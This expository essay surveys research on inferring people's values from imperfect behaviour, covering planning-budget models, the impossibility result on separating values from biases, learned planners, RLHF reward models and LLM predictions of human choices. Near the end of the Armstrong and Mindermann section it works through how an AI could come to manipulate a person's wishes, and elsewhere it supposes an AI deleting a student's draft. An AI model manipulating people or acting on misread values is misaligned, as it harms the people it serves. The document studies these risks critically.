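Some mistakes happen because people can't think through every consequence. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person who searches for a plan until she has considered a certain number of situations, carries out what she has found, and plans again when that runs out or something unexpected happens. The number varies at random from one search to the next and averages about 38 in their main experiments.

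In one test, a person moves through a maze with three gems, several locked doors, and keys that each work once. She wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door, and uses her first key on the nearest of them. She should have collected two other keys first, and now she can't reach the gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer rules out the red gem when she walks past its door, and concludes that she wants the blue one when she unlocks the first door towards it. An observer that assumes perfect planning would conclude that she never wanted the blue gem.

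Eight people also guessed the goal at intervals during ten such attempts, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average guesses, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-choice observer. The two observers differed clearly when the person turned round to fetch a key she had missed. The noisy-choice observer could treat her walking back as the correction of earlier slips, so it continued to favour the wrong gem after she turned.

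The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows how often each method's top guess was correct in the gem maze (chance is 33%) and in a game where the person stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words (chance is 20%). The noisy-choice observer had to compute good behaviour for every goal in advance. One version sampled situations at random, and the other was given the situations that would come up.

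| Method | Gems, a quarter of the way through | Gems, three quarters | Words, a quarter | Words, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited planning | 74% | 74% | 78% | 91% |
| Noisy choice | 33% | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| Noisy choice with advance access | 44% | 80% | 73% | 96% |

The ordinary noisy-choice observer did no better than chance in the gem maze because its calculation hadn't converged. This failure is better evidence of how much computation the method needs than of which model of people is right. With advance access, the noisy-choice observer overtook the limited-planning observer by the later stage. The limited-planning observer recognised goals earlier and needed no advance access, but it was helped somewhat by the test data, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the inefficient attempts with their own model of planning.

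A harder test used five real people, with 30 attempts each. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the method identified the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the model needn't match a person's planning exactly. But the method only had to choose among three gems or five words, and nobody can give an AI a complete list of what people might want.

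### Inferring how far ahead a person plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the typical planning limit in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead infer the limit from behaviour, and call it an inference budget.

In one example, a person in a maze can go to a blue star or an orange star. She goes to the orange one when both are easy to find. In a more confusing maze she goes to the blue one, although the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. The noisy-choice model has to predict the same behaviour in both mazes, because its predictions depend only on how good each action is, not on how hard that is to work out. A model that limits how much she can plan explains the change. An assistant using that model can infer that she still wants the orange star and needs a hint about the route.

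An observer can often test many planning budgets with no more computation than the largest one requires. If a search can stop at any point and still give an answer, then a search that looks 20 steps ahead also produces the results for one step, two steps and so on, so a single run lets the observer test every budget up to 20.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the mazes, simulated people with budgets of 1 to 20 steps headed for exits they valued differently. In the language task, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out, and the budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the listener would interpret the words. In chess, the budget was the amount of search before a move. They compared the method with noisy choice in the first two tasks, and in chess with an existing method that adjusts how much players rely on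 search and how much on habit.

| Task | What the observer predicted | With an inferred budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Next step | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The improvement was large only in the mazes, where the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumes. The observer inferred their budgets almost perfectly but still predicted most of their steps wrongly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrongly inferred rewards, although the simulated people's choices were also partly random. Either way, modelling the planning correctly didn't guarantee inferring the right values. With real people, the gains were tiny, and in one comparison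 the budget model did worse than the noisy-choice model.

The inferred budgets are more plausible than the accuracy figures might suggest. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to describe colours literally, while better players sometimes allowed for how the listener might misunderstand. But the chess experiment assumed that every player wanted to win, so it tested only whether the method can measure ability when the goal is known.

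Kim and colleagues also let the planning depth vary in their study of road crossing and overtaking, and they found larger gains with real people. But they too measured only how well the method predicted actions.

### How a planning budget limits ability

The same limit on computation lets a person plan further ahead in some tasks than in others. Suppose she can consider 20 situations before she acts. If each step offers two options, she can look three steps ahead, which means considering 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 situations, but a fourth step would bring the total to 30. With four options per step, she can look only two steps ahead. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, she can't even consider every first move. Real players look further ahead by ignoring most of the bad moves, but the number of options still affects how far they can plan.

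A limited planning budget avoids some of the problems with a likelihood that falls once a person's intelligence score passes a fixed value. A long run of easy successes no longer counts against a proposed goal, because the model predicts success on easy choices however many there are. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the observer doesn't have to adjust it after seeing more decisions. The model also predicts which choices are too hard for the person, which her total score doesn't show.

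A person is still likely to make a mistake only when the wrong option looks better at the point where she stops searching, such as when unlocking the nearest door seems to bring her closer to the gem.

A limited planning budget also can't explain every mistake. For example, the woman at the bakery doesn't need to search through many situations to realise that cake has calories.

### Mistakes that save effort

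The budget in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model reflects a principle called *resource rationality*. Thinking takes time and effort, so it makes sense to stop when more thought wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify them. Somebody who compares mortgages for a month and chooses a sandwich in five seconds may be dividing her effort sensibly, even if she often misses the sandwich she would like most. The time she spends on each decision is then evidence of how much she cares about it. An observer that assumes the same budget for both decisions would miss that evidence and might also misread her choice of sandwich.

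Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, provide a general framework for models of this kind. They start with a planner that turns settings into behaviour, and then run the inference backwards to find the settings that best explain what a person did. Most earlier methods fit the framework as special cases that infer only a utility function. In their own example, a person pays a price for departing from her default behaviour, from her prior knowledge of the world, and from her usual beliefs. The first of these prices leads to the rule

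P(a | s) ∝ default(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where default(a) is how likely she would be to take the action without thinking, and α is the price of departing from that default. If the default treats all actions alike, this is the noisy-choice model with β = 1/α. So noisy choice can itself describe a person who finds careful decisions costly.

A default that favours one action makes the rule more flexible. Suppose the woman at the bakery is better off by one unit if she walks on, α is 1, and habit alone would make her buy cake on 95% of Fridays. She then buys it on 87% of Fridays, although she would rather not. The ordinary noisy-choice model can't produce this pattern.

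### The cost of a more detailed model

That flexibility also makes it harder to draw conclusions. Suppose the observer is comparing two explanations of ten Friday cakes in a row. One is that the woman wants the cake and chooses noisily with β = 1, and the other is that she cares about her weight but has a Friday habit. Both need an extra clause about Fridays, so the simplicity prior barely favours either, and they predict the other days equally well. If the observer assumes a habit strength of 95%, the ten Fridays favour the habit by 6 to 1. If it assumes 80%, they favour the wish for cake by nearly 8 to 1. The conclusion about her values therefore depends on a number that the observer made up. Inferring the habit's strength from the purchases doesn't solve this, because the strongest possible habit always fits an unbroken run of Fridays best.

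Jarrett and colleagues show a similar problem with simulated doctors. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 36, and each test deducts 1 point and is right 70% of the time. If half of all patients have the disease, the probability that a patient has it is 84% after two positive results in a row and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third before diagnosing the disease, but two biased doctors stop after the second, one because he overestimates how much each test reveals and the other because he settles for too little evidence, even though he reads the tests correctly.

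Ordinary IRL, which ignored these biases, underestimated how much both doctors cared about misdiagnosis. Its estimates were that the first doctor treated a wrong diagnosis as 2.7 times as bad as a right one was good, and the second as 2.6 times, when the true figure was 3.6 for both. Jarrett and colleagues' method could tell the two biases apart, but only because they had given it the true utility function. This suits a hospital that knows what its doctors should be aiming for and wants to find out where they go wrong, but an observer trying to learn someone's values doesn't have their utility function to start with.

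The observer also can't infer a bias that nobody included in its model. Evans and colleagues asked people whether Alice might have wanted a change after eating at the café twice. Their model has no setting for a love of variety, so it would have to attribute such a person's choices to temptation, false beliefs or noise, and could get her preferences wrong. Adding a setting for every known bias quickly increases the computation required. Evans and colleagues' program checks a grid of possible people, and ten values for each of six settings already produce a million of them. Researchers could let the observer learn the planner from data instead of listing the biases by hand, but it would then have even fewer constraints to keep it from interpreting a wish as a mistake.

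## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An observer that learns a person's planner from data has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the behaviour they produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can determine the reward function on its own. They also argue that Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't solve the problem.

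In the easiest version of the task, the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in situations she will never meet, and how the world responds to her actions, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. The observer only has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce this policy, so that p(R) = π.

Such a pair exists for every possible reward function R, because the observer can combine R with a planner that ignores it and always returns π. The table gives five pairs that all reproduce the routine of the woman who buys cake at the bakery on Fridays and walks past on other days.

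| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Does what is best, but gives in on Fridays | Weight | To stay off cake |
| Copying | Always does what is best | One point for each thing she does | Exactly what she does |
| Indifferent | Follows her routine whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
| Perverse | Always does what is worst | Minus one point for each thing she does | Anything but what she does |
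| Reversed | Does what is worst, except on Fridays | Cake (Weight with its sign reversed) | Cake every day |

The first pair is reasonable only if she does regret the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the copying, indifferent and perverse pairs *degenerate*.

An assistant that accepts the reasonable pair would help her get past the bakery on Fridays, while one that accepts the reversed pair would bring her cake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to measure the danger. If any reward function is possible, then whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best choice by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose bringing cake is worth 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and bringing none is worth the opposite. An assistant that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best choice,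 and the largest possible shortfall is 2. Any other rule does worse than the coin under one of the two reward functions.

The ambiguities in ordinary IRL are milder. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. If several reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, an observer can separate them by watching a perfect agent in enough other environments. That doesn't work for an imperfect person with an unknown planner, because all five pairs also predict the same behaviour in every other environment.

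### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

An observer who prefers simple hypotheses can usually overcome results like this. Here, the observer would give each pair the prior weight 2^(−K(p, R)), where K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both p and R. Every pair in the table reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so they all have the same likelihood and only the prior can separate them.

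Suppose the shortest description of the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits. Any pair that reproduces the policy also describes it, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. If the instruction to run it takes 10 bits, the pair must take at least 990 bits, because a shorter pair would describe the policy in fewer than 1,000 bits.

The copying pair consists of the policy, an instruction to reward whatever the policy does, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the extra parts take 20 bits, the pair takes 1,020 bits, at most 30 more than the shortest possible pair. The indifferent and perverse pairs are about as short, because they also consist of the policy and a few simple instructions.

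The reasonable pair must contain all the information in the policy and specify which parts of it are mistakes. If that takes 1,200 bits, its prior weight is 2^(−180) times the copying pair's. The reversed pair is only a few bits longer than the reasonable one, because it adds only an instruction to flip the sign of the reward function and another for the planner to flip it back.

Someone could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express the simple operations briefly. They prove that in those languages the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, and that reversing a pair makes it only slightly longer.

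They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and support this by pointing out how much information a judgement about mistakes contains. In *anchoring*, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for chocolate, for wine and for each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study. In another, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer that knew everything people do would still need more information to decide whose judgement to use.

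A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that this evidence shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the policy, which is complicated too. Armstrong replied that the reasonable pair specifies both the policy and the person's biases, so it must be longer unless some short procedure can derive the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, though that is only weak evidence that none exists. Even if the critic is right, the reasonable pair is only as simple as the copying and reversed pairs.

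The critic also objected that the argument would count against Occam's razor in science, where it works well, because one could reverse any scientific theory and then reverse its predictions back. But a scientist can use two theories interchangeably if they always give the same predictions. An AI that wants to help someone uses the reward function without the planner, so getting the sign right matters a great deal. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Finding out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences is a different task, and the simplest account that predicts people may be no use for it.

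Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If the observer counts running time as well as length, the degenerate pairs still score well, because they needn't take much longer to run than the policy. Penalising only the planner's length favours the copying pair, and penalising only the reward function's length favours the indifferent pair. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex. This rules out the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that copies the policy in some situations and ignores the reward in others.

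### Why bias is harder to handle than noise

If people were rational apart from random noise, the observer could describe all their mistakes briefly. Armstrong argues that bias is much harder to handle because it has a pattern, which the observer has to attribute to the person's values or to their mistakes.

In his example, a person values a cordless keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5. If an experimenter first asks her for the last two digits of her social security number, her offer becomes three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of that number, with the same random variation. If the digits are 80, she offers $38.75 on average.

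The simplest explanation is that she values the keyboard at $25 and her offers are noisy. If the experimenter gives many such people random digits and asks each for an offer, each offer counts against this explanation by about 2.6 bits on average. So if a clause about the digits adds 20 bits to the explanation's length, the observer should usually add one after about eight offers. But the clause could go in the planner, so that the digits distort her judgement, or in the reward function, so that she really does value keyboards more when her digits are high. Both versions fit equally well and are about equally long, so more data would make the observer surer that the digits matter without showing which version is right.

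If the observer penalised complexity in the reward function more heavily than in the planner, it would draw the right conclusion about the keyboard. But Armstrong notes that people also have complex preferences, for instance about cooking and music, and this observer would tend to treat them as biases.

### What the intelligence score rules out

Unlike the simplicity prior, the 2022 proposal assumes a likelihood that rises with g, so the observer favours reward functions under which the person does better than most random policies. The table gives the scores for two weeks at the bakery, with all 1,024 sequences of choices equally likely.

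| Pair | Random policies that do at least as well as hers | g |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 56 | 4.2 |
| Copying | 1 | 10 |
| Indifferent | 1,024 | 0 |
| Perverse | 1,024 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1,013 | 0.02 |

This deals well with the perverse pair, which makes her the worst possible agent by her own reward function. That pair scores 0, and its reward function takes as many bits to describe as her whole policy. The indifferent pair's reward function takes almost no bits to describe but also scores 0, so any goal whose g exceeds its own length beats the indifferent pair. The reversed pair loses because a person who does well by one goal does badly by its opposite.

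The copying pair is harder to exclude because no reward function can give the person a higher score. A real goal can reliably beat it only if the random policies come from a simplicity prior. A likelihood that falls at very high scores would help exclude the copying pair, since under this pair the person acts perfectly.

Systematic biases remain a problem under the 2^g rule, because treating a habit as a wish can still raise g by more than the extra bits it requires. The rule also assumes that people do better than chance by their own values. Suppose the woman cares about her weight but buys cake on seven days out of ten. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 968 do at least as well as hers under Weight, but only 176 do under Cake. The observer therefore concludes, at odds of 5.5 to 1, that she wants cake every day. Changing the rule so that it falls at high g doesn't correct this, because her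 g is only 0.1 under Weight and 2.5 under Cake.

When a reader raised Armstrong's result, one of the 2022 scholars compared the preference for a high g to two assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019). The assumptions are that a person plans in the same way in similar environments and that the person's planning is close to optimal.

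Favouring a high g resembles assuming that people are close to optimal. But the assumption of consistent planning has no real counterpart in the 2022 formula, which contains no planner and reduces all of a person's mistakes to a single number. An observer using the formula may learn that the woman gives in to temptation at the bakery, but can't use this to interpret what she does at the pub.

### Learning the planner from data

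Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a bias in advance, because a wrong choice can do harm. Their example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An AI that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

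One approach uses a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and gives a probability for each move. Researchers who know the rewards can train the network on a person's behaviour. They can also keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's predicted moves match the person's. They cannot reliably learn both from behaviour without further assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour.

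Shah and colleagues tried two ways to separate values from mistakes, both of which assume that the person plans in the same way on every map. In the first, a network learned how the person plans from 7,000 maps on which the rewards were known, and was then used to infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the second, none of the rewards were known. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect agent, then adapted it to the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps while inferring the rewards. Starting from a perfect planner makes the network likely to end up near one.

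In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, Shah said he couldn't formally define what it means to plan the same way on different maps. A single planner could always contain a separate rule for every map. In practice, the researchers used one network for all the maps and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

The experiments used simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes sent people sideways. One kind of person was perfect, and the others were naive about temptation, sophisticated about it, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind came in two versions, one that always took the action that seemed best and one that chose with some randomness.

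The researchers then worked out the best route under the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it collected. The table shows averages of their published results for the six people without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| What the observer did | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
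| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting near perfect | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned the planner, with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner helped on average. The largest gains over assuming noisy choice came from noisy people who struggled with temptation. When the observer knew some rewards and learned the planner, it collected about 99% of the possible reward for these people. When it assumed noisy choice, it collected 77% for the naive ones and 75% for the sophisticated ones.

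Without noise, learning the planner worked no better than assuming perfection, even though five of the six people were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that these people usually reached the best square eventually, so an observer that assumed perfection could still identify it. Shah told Filan that the test mostly required identifying the best square. A test that depended on finer details of what people want might have shown a clearer difference between the methods.

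The observer that made neither assumption collected about as much reward as it would have with a random reward function. Yet when the researchers kept the rewards and moved the walls, it predicted the simulated people's moves best, getting 69% right on average, compared with 61% for the observer that started near perfect. It led for all twelve simulated people. The observer that best predicted behaviour had learned almost nothing about values, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice.

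The neural network also introduced errors. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation of how a perfect person would plan, the observer collected 98% of the reward for perfect people, compared with 87% to 89% with learned planners. They conclude that the network's errors are much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. But the exact calculation averaged 96% for people without noise and only 48% for people with noise, so it did worse than the learned planners over all twelve.

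Shah was surprised that knowing some of the rewards helped so little. For overconfident people, the observer that knew some of the rewards did worse than the one that started by assuming people were nearly perfect. Shah and colleagues think this assumption helped because it was true of most of the simulated people.

It would also be hard to know real people's rewards. Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But that holds only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the observer is trying to discover. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would limit what an observer could learn about someone's dietary choices from their behaviour in a lottery.

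By the time of the interview, Shah had come to think that noisy choice was a fairly reasonable model, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected an observer using it to misread systematic mistakes as wishes. He and Filan discussed somebody who eats cake but wears a seat belt. An observer that assumes people choose perfectly can conclude that this person minds dying in a car crash but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes, rather than that they don't care about living.

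### Kosoy's reply and her uniqueness conjecture

Every such distinction makes the reward function longer, and Kosoy relies on this added length to exclude contrived goals. Her measure, ADAM, takes the length of the simplest policy that serves a goal as well as the person does and subtracts the length of the goal. The copying function scores about zero. The indifferent function also scores about zero, because even the simplest policy serves it perfectly. The perverse and reversed functions score below zero, because a simple policy usually serves them as well as the person does and their own length is still subtracted.

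Kosoy's measure gives credit for success. It never describes the planner, so a pair of planner and reward function gains no advantage by reproducing every detail of somebody's behaviour.

But excluding contrived goals doesn't guarantee that only one goal remains. Kosoy looked at the easiest case, in which the agent is perfect and the observer knows its beliefs about which worlds are likely. She conjectured that two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂ that share an optimal policy must be *locally equivalent*. This means that every possible history of actions and observations has a long enough opening that, among all histories sharing it, U₁ equals αU₂ + β for some positive α and some β. Both constants could differ from one group of histories to another.

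A reader suspected that the conjecture was false and gave the example of an AI that plays Go. If one strange board position counts as −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture failed as stated. Setting a utility function to zero for everything that follows an action the agent never takes leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but the new function isn't locally equivalent to the original.

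Another reader found a counterexample in which both utility functions depend only on how long a repeated pattern lasts from the start. Each further repetition halves the distance to a perfect score under U₁ and cuts it to a third under U₂. With suitable beliefs about the world, the best policy under both is to keep the pattern going. But no single α and β can convert U₁ into U₂, even among histories where the pattern lasts a very long time. Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture might still be true.

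The counterexamples matter for an AI meant to improve on the person it learns from. Such an AI may take actions the person never would, and the person's behaviour may not be enough to establish how good the results would be.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that what is the case doesn't imply what ought to be. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

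Kosoy also considers the problem normative. She argues that asking whether an AI is aligned only makes sense if people have more or less well-defined values. Anyone who asks has therefore already adopted a model in which people have such values, even if that model is imperfect.

A normative assumption can be much simpler than the values it identifies. Armstrong describes a program that searches an artificial agent's code for one part that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program finds both, and can confirm that the agent acts by running the second part on the first, it returns the scoring part as the reward function. Otherwise it returns zero. The search program could be short even if the reward function it finds is enormous. The program can't work for every agent, because no program can determine in general what another program does. It would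 also return zero for a human brain. Armstrong expects a version for people to be more complicated, but sees no reason it must be as complicated as human values.

Looking inside an agent can help separate its values from its mistakes when behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent bets as if he had the one hand that beats it. She decides to stay in. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to stay in. An observer that could see whether she had relied on the cards or on his behaviour could tell which one she has. But it would first have to work out what the quantities in her head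 stand for, since the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

We could also watch how a card player plays when she knows her opponent's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret such behaviour.

The observer also needs a normative assumption to decide whether behaviour under manipulation shows what people want. A person's policy includes what she would do after seeing a misleading advertisement, and an observer could treat the resulting purchase as a mistake or as a new wish. Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving even a small probability to the view that the new wish counts can lead an AI to manipulate people. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that the wishes it creates by manipulation don't count. If it leaves a woman alone, she gets 50 units of what she wants. If it makes her want something that is easy to supply, she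 gets 49.8 units by her original wishes, or 100 if the new ones count. The probability-weighted average is 50.3, more than the 50 she gets if left alone, so the AI manipulates her.

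## How rational language models take people to be

AI systems in everyday use also depend on a model of the people they learn from. When developers train a chatbot, they choose a formula for part of that model. The rest consists of implicit expectations about people that a language model picks up from text.

### The choice rule inside a reward model

Developers commonly train chatbots by showing raters two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model is the observer here, and the raters are the people whose values it infers.

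The usual way to get from comparisons to scores, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength p and assumes that a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

This is the noisy-choice model for two options, with β = 1. Developers then look for the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes.

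Setting β to 1 isn't a problem if all raters are equally reliable, because the reward model can rescale its scores to compensate. But suppose half the raters are careful, with a β of 3, and half are careless, with a β of 0.3. When one answer is better by one unit, raters prefer it 76% of the time, and the reward model infers a gap of 1.2. When the gap is two units, they prefer the better answer 82% of the time, and the reward model infers a gap of 1.5. It ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the larger gap.

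The ranking can go wrong if careful and careless raters see different material. For example, if the careful raters compare answers that differ in politeness and the careless ones compare answers that differ in accuracy, the reward model overrates politeness.

Raters may also want different things. If 73% of raters choose one answer, they may all think it is one unit better and slip 27% of the time, or 27% may prefer the other answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons between two answers can't identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are needed. Suppose each rater compares only one pair, and the pool splits evenly on every pair from answers A, B and C. The raters may all be guessing, or half may rank the answers A, B, C and half C, B, A. Full rankings would distinguish these cases, because raters who guess would put B first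 a third of the time, while the two opposed groups never would.

### A bias that most raters share

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias that most raters share. In one puzzle, most people who read a description of Linda, a former student activist, say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three quarters of raters prefer the wrong answer, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives it a score 1.1 units higher than the right one, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise.

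*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The higher the estimate, the closer β gets to zero, where the comparison has no influence. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose, so a comparison from someone who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps nearly full weight.

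The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β preferred biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it. But the adjustment has to be large. With three biased labels for every correct one, even with a perfect detector, the right answer scores higher only if β for the biased choices is less than a third of β for the others.

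The detector also needed correcting, because its judgements were reversed for some kinds of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find and fix these errors, which they could do because their questions had agreed answers. There is no agreed answer to whether a woman was mistaken to buy cake on Friday, so a language model judging this would need an accurate picture of how people make mistakes.

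### What five models predicted in 2024

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used choices between gambles to test how rational language models take people to be. Their human data covered 9,831 problems from a collection of 13,006, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers asked five language models what a participant would choose. In one condition the models answered immediately, and in the other they reasoned step by step first.

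They compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with the option that had the highest expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability). The table shows the correlations. Claude 3 Opus made predictions only with reasoning.

| Model | With people, immediate | With people, reasoning | With expected value, immediate | With expected value, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
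| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. With reasoning, every model therefore predicted that people would maximize money more consistently than the participants did. But four of the five models also predicted people's choices better than expected value alone does, so their predictions reflected something about how people depart from it.

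Another drawback of reasoning was that it produced a single firm answer to each problem, while people's choices were usually split. If 60% of people choose gamble A, predicting A with certainty is off by 40 percentage points. With reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.14 to 0.16, even though its correlation with people's choices improved.

The prompt probably contributed to the result by describing the participant as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which suggests calculating expected value. GPT-4o could also predict less rational behaviour. When the researchers replaced the person in the prompt with a monkey, the model's predictions correlated less with expected value (0.87 instead of about 0.97) and more with what people had chosen (0.63 instead of about 0.54).

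Expected value is also a debatable standard for these gambles. According to the prompt, participants received 10% of their reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. Suppose machine A pays $10 for certain, and machine B pays $50 or takes $50 with equal probability. A has the higher expected value, but its bonus is $1, while B's bonus averages $2.50 because it is $5 after a win and nothing after a loss. Someone who picks B to earn a larger bonus on average counts as irrational by the expected-value standard. Some of the apparent mistakes in the data may be choices like this.

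### Inferring preferences from choices

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the models to infer people's preferences from their choices. They used 47 choices between bags of candy from an earlier psychology study, in which people had ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, someone who takes one black candy over a bag of four others seems to like black candy a lot, while someone who takes the only bag on offer reveals nothing. The earlier study also had a version with electric shocks.

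GPT-4o with reasoning agreed closely with people, at a correlation of 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. People's rankings for candy correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational observer. This observer is rational in a weaker sense than the one used in the gambling test, because it uses the noisy-choice model with Bayes' rule. People and GPT-4o therefore both drew roughly the same conclusions as the observer at the bakery would.

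The test measured agreement with other people's guesses, not with anyone's real tastes. If people expect others to choose sensibly, they may find an overly rational simulation of a person convincing. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest training one model to match what people expect of others and another to match how people behave.

### What newer models do

Liu and colleagues first posted their results in June 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on current models. Most later studies test what models choose for themselves, which is weaker evidence because a model that always takes the better gamble might still correctly predict that people won't.

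Many newer models follow expected value closely in their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when gambling had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower. The older GPT-4o-mini gambled 83% and 54% of the time. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave one set of gambles to both 20 language models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with expected value at 0.86 or more, and conversational models' choices at less than 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. By comparing related versions of open models, they traced the difference between reasoning and conversational models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

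Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning moved models towards choosing by expected value. But the small model they studied most closely strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds, even when it reasoned. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, though less erratically.

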